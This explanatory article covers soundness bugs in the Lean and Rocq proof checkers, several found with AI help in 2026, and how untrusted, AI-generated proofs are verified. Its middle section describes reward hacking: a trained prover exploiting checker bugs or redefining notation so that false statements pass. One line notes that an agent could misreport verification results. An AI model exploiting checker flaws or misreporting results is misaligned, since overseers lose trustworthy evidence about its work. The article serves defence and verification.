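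- *Axioms.* Users can add axioms to Lean's three standard ones, and an added axiom may contradict the others. Lean also records an unfinished proof as an axiom.
- *Compiled evaluation.* To save time, a proof can have Lean compile a program and run it at full speed, instead of leaving the kernel to work through it. The proof then relies on the compiler too.
- *File loading.* Lean stores its results in binary files, and some tools load these without checking their format. A specially made file could corrupt the program that loads it.
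- *Supporting software.* Lean's kernel relies on a runtime, which manages memory, and usually on GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can, in rare cases, lead Lean to a false result.
- *The operating system and the hardware.*

### Soundness bugs in Lean and Rocq

A soundness bug lets a checker accept an invalid proof. The worst ones allow a proof of "false", and so of anything.

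Rocq's developers keep a public list of such bugs. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues estimated that people had found about one critical bug a year. One from 2015 was in a fast evaluator, which confused the cases of a data type with several hundred cases. Lean's developers hoped that simpler rules would help them avoid such bugs, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version.

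That changed in 2026. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes a spike in reported bugs in Lean and other proof assistants to AI models that had become very good at finding them. The next table lists five bugs from the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. In the last column, comparator is Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, and nanoda is an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

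| Fix released | Fault | Who found it | What would catch a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | missing check on one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator |
| 28 July | missing check on nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | a current version of nanoda |
| 14 September | the result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda |
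| 14 September | missing check on whether something is a proposition | Selsam, with the same models | probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | overflow of a counter in the runtime | Selsam, with the same models | any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |

The August notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, list three more bugs, which makes eight in under two months. The five bugs in the table all require specially constructed input, which people don't produce when they write proofs normally. These bugs matter to anyone who receives proofs from an untrusted source.

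The second bug in the table let Lean's kernel accept the Collatz disproof that Kumar published on 25 July. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes what happened in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "false" and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. The kernel had failed to check part of a definition. nanoda did check that part, but older versions had an unrelated bug that made them accept what the disproof put there. nanoda's bug had been fixed only a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

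A small kernel can still contain complicated rules. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle. But Isabelle builds its data types from simpler definitions outside the kernel, so if that construction contains a mistake, the definition is normally rejected. Lean's kernel has the rules for data types built in, and a missing check there led to a proof of "false".

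Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a fault outside the kernel. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method when it found a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. This disagreement led to a contradiction, which allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days. Anyone who listed the axioms behind the "proof" would have seen an extra one for the compiled computation.

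### A reward for finding bugs

Most people who write proofs have no reason to look for bugs in the checker. But a prover that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving a theorem. Exploiting a bug may even earn it more in total, because a proof of "false" can be used to prove any statement, including those that are false or too hard to prove otherwise.

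AlphaProof, for example, trained on about 80 million formal statements. If each proof attempt had a one in ten million chance of hitting a bug by accident, a single attempt at each statement would hit it about eight times. Training would then make similar attempts more likely, even if the prover didn't understand that it was cheating.

Jason Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's discussion forum that provers trained by reinforcement learning could easily find exploits and learn to repeat them. He cited a subtle case in which Lean showed no error on some of a DeepSeek prover's unfinished proofs, although the kernel had never accepted them.

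Rute also pointed out that a file can give the plus sign a new meaning, under which "1 + 0 = 0" is true. Such a file passes the ordinary build, a second run through the kernel and a check of the axioms. The kernel is working correctly, so the only defence is to have someone other than the prover decide what the statement means.

Breitner is less worried about deliberate cheating. In December 2026 he wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. His observation covers only attempts that somebody noticed. It is reassuring about agents that write proofs on request, but training could still reinforce an exploit that a model finds by accident.

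A developer can reduce the risk by letting a prover submit only ordinary tactics, since the known bugs mostly need lower-level access. The developer can also mix statements known to be false into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, there is a bug or a bad axiom, and the developer can stop training before the prover learns to rely on it.

### Checking an untrusted proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to mislead the user or attack the computer. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious ones. A careful check of such a proof has four steps:

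1. *Fix the statement separately.* Someone other than the prover writes the statement in its own file, which imports only trusted libraries. The theorem in the submitted proof has to match this statement, including every definition it uses.
2. *List the axioms.* Lean can print every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. Anything beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation. This step exposes unfinished proofs and compiled evaluation.
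3. *Recheck the exported proof in a clean process.* Proof files can run arbitrary code while Lean builds them, so the build takes place in a sandbox, which limits what that code can reach. Lean then exports the finished proof as plain data, and a fresh copy of the kernel checks it.
4. *Run an independent kernel.* A second checker, which somebody else wrote in another language, goes through the same export.

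Comparator automates all four once someone has written the statement. It doesn't load Lean's binary files itself, in case one contains an attack. According to Lean's *Comparator*, its guarantee assumes that the sandbox works, that at least one of the two kernels is correct, and that nobody has already compiled the untrusted proof on the same machine. Compiling it there could have altered the file with the trusted statement. The sandbox in turn depends on the operating system and the hardware. Proofs that use compiled evaluation have to be rewritten first because the external checkers have no access to Lean's compiler.

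Comparator can't always judge an answer that the prover fills in. If a problem asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the prover could define its answer as "the Riemann Hypothesis" and then prove that this answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. The kernel would accept the proof, so a person or another program has to check the answer.

The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026 shows the procedure at full scale. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) records the checks made on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The kernel accepted every file on a second run, and nanoda accepted the full export in under 28 minutes. Sutherland's build used Lean 4.33.1, which predates the version whose release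 notes list the September fixes, so the results from other checkers mattered more.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, whose AI model had also helped write the proof. A faulty or dishonest agent could misreport a result. However, dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same export, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. A random hardware fault would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong verdict on so many machines.

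### Verified checkers

Developers can try to prove that a checker has no bugs, instead of looking for them one at a time. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a kernel written in Lean can be the subject of a Lean proof. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro gives this as one reason for writing such a kernel. He had only begun to verify it when the paper appeared. His kernel handles data types with code ported from the official kernel, so it inherited the bug behind the Collatz disproof. A completed proof that the code follows Lean's rules would have exposed the missing check.

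The MetaRocq project formally defined Rocq's core logic, wrote a checker for it, and proved in Rocq that the checker accepts exactly what the definition allows. The verified checker leaves out some features of Rocq, including its module system. The proof assumes that every computation in the logic eventually ends.

Breitner responded to the bugs of 2026 with con-leche, a verified checker for Lean. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof. According to the communities' statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These proofs are relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so they address possible flaws in Lean's logic as well as mistakes in the checkers' code.

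Even a verified checker has a trusted base, which includes the compiler that turns its code into machine instructions and the program that checked the proof of its correctness. The runtime matters too. The overflow in Lean's runtime could have caused even a kernel with perfect code to accept a false proof.

### What a system cannot prove about itself

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what any of these projects can achieve, because a consistent formal system of the kind his first theorem covers cannot prove its own consistency.

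An exact checker for Lean's logic accepts every valid proof, so if it never accepts a proof of "false", no valid proof of "false" exists and the logic is consistent. Lean can prove that its own logic is consistent only if that logic is inconsistent. A proof in Lean that the checker never accepts a proof of "false" would therefore give no reason to trust the checker.

The theorem still allows Lean to prove that a checker's code follows the rules of Lean's logic, because such a proof doesn't show that the rules themselves are free of contradiction. Showing that requires an assumption that Lean can't prove. Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory remains consistent with added axioms about very large infinite sets. MetaRocq similarly assumes, without proof, that all computations in Rocq's core logic end, which implies that the logic is consistent.

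The stronger assumption can then be doubted too. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence of its consistency but not a proof. In practice, the code has been the greater risk. De Moura calls the Collatz bug an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving that code is free of such bugs.

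### Bug hunters and second checkers

A second party can help with an unreliable checker either by hunting for bugs or by checking each proof again.

A bug hunter, such as the models Selsam used, searches for any false statement that the checker accepts. Rewarding it is simple, because an accepted proof of "false" always means that the checker or the axioms are faulty. It can search without being told which theorems people want to prove, and fixing each bug it finds protects all later theorems. If it finds nothing, the checker may still have bugs that a better hunter would find.

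A second checker rechecks a submitted proof, and how much it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one invalid proof in a million. But a prover that knows a bug in each may be able to exploit both in one proof, as in the Collatz disproof, which both checkers then accept every time. Checkers can also share a bug, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did with the missing check on propositions.

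More checkers make a combined exploit harder, provided they don't share code. The Lean Kernel Arena had 36 checkers in December 2026, and Breitner and his colleagues encourage people to add more.

If two checkers disagree, developers can look for the cause without arguing about the theorem. As in refereed delegation, they can find the first definition or lemma on which the verdicts differ, then compare it with the written rules. A rejection by one checker does not show that the proof is invalid, because the checker may lack a feature or run out of memory.

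Neither bug hunting nor running a second checker is a debate about a particular theorem. The bug hunter ignores the theorem, and the second checker applies fixed rules to the same proof without replying to the prover. A second checker takes little enough computation to run on every important result. Bug hunting takes more computation and a capable AI system, but a developer should do it before training a prover against the checker, because training could teach the prover to exploit any remaining bug. After each fix, a library's maintainers can recheck its stored proofs with the corrected kernel to find any that relied on the bug.
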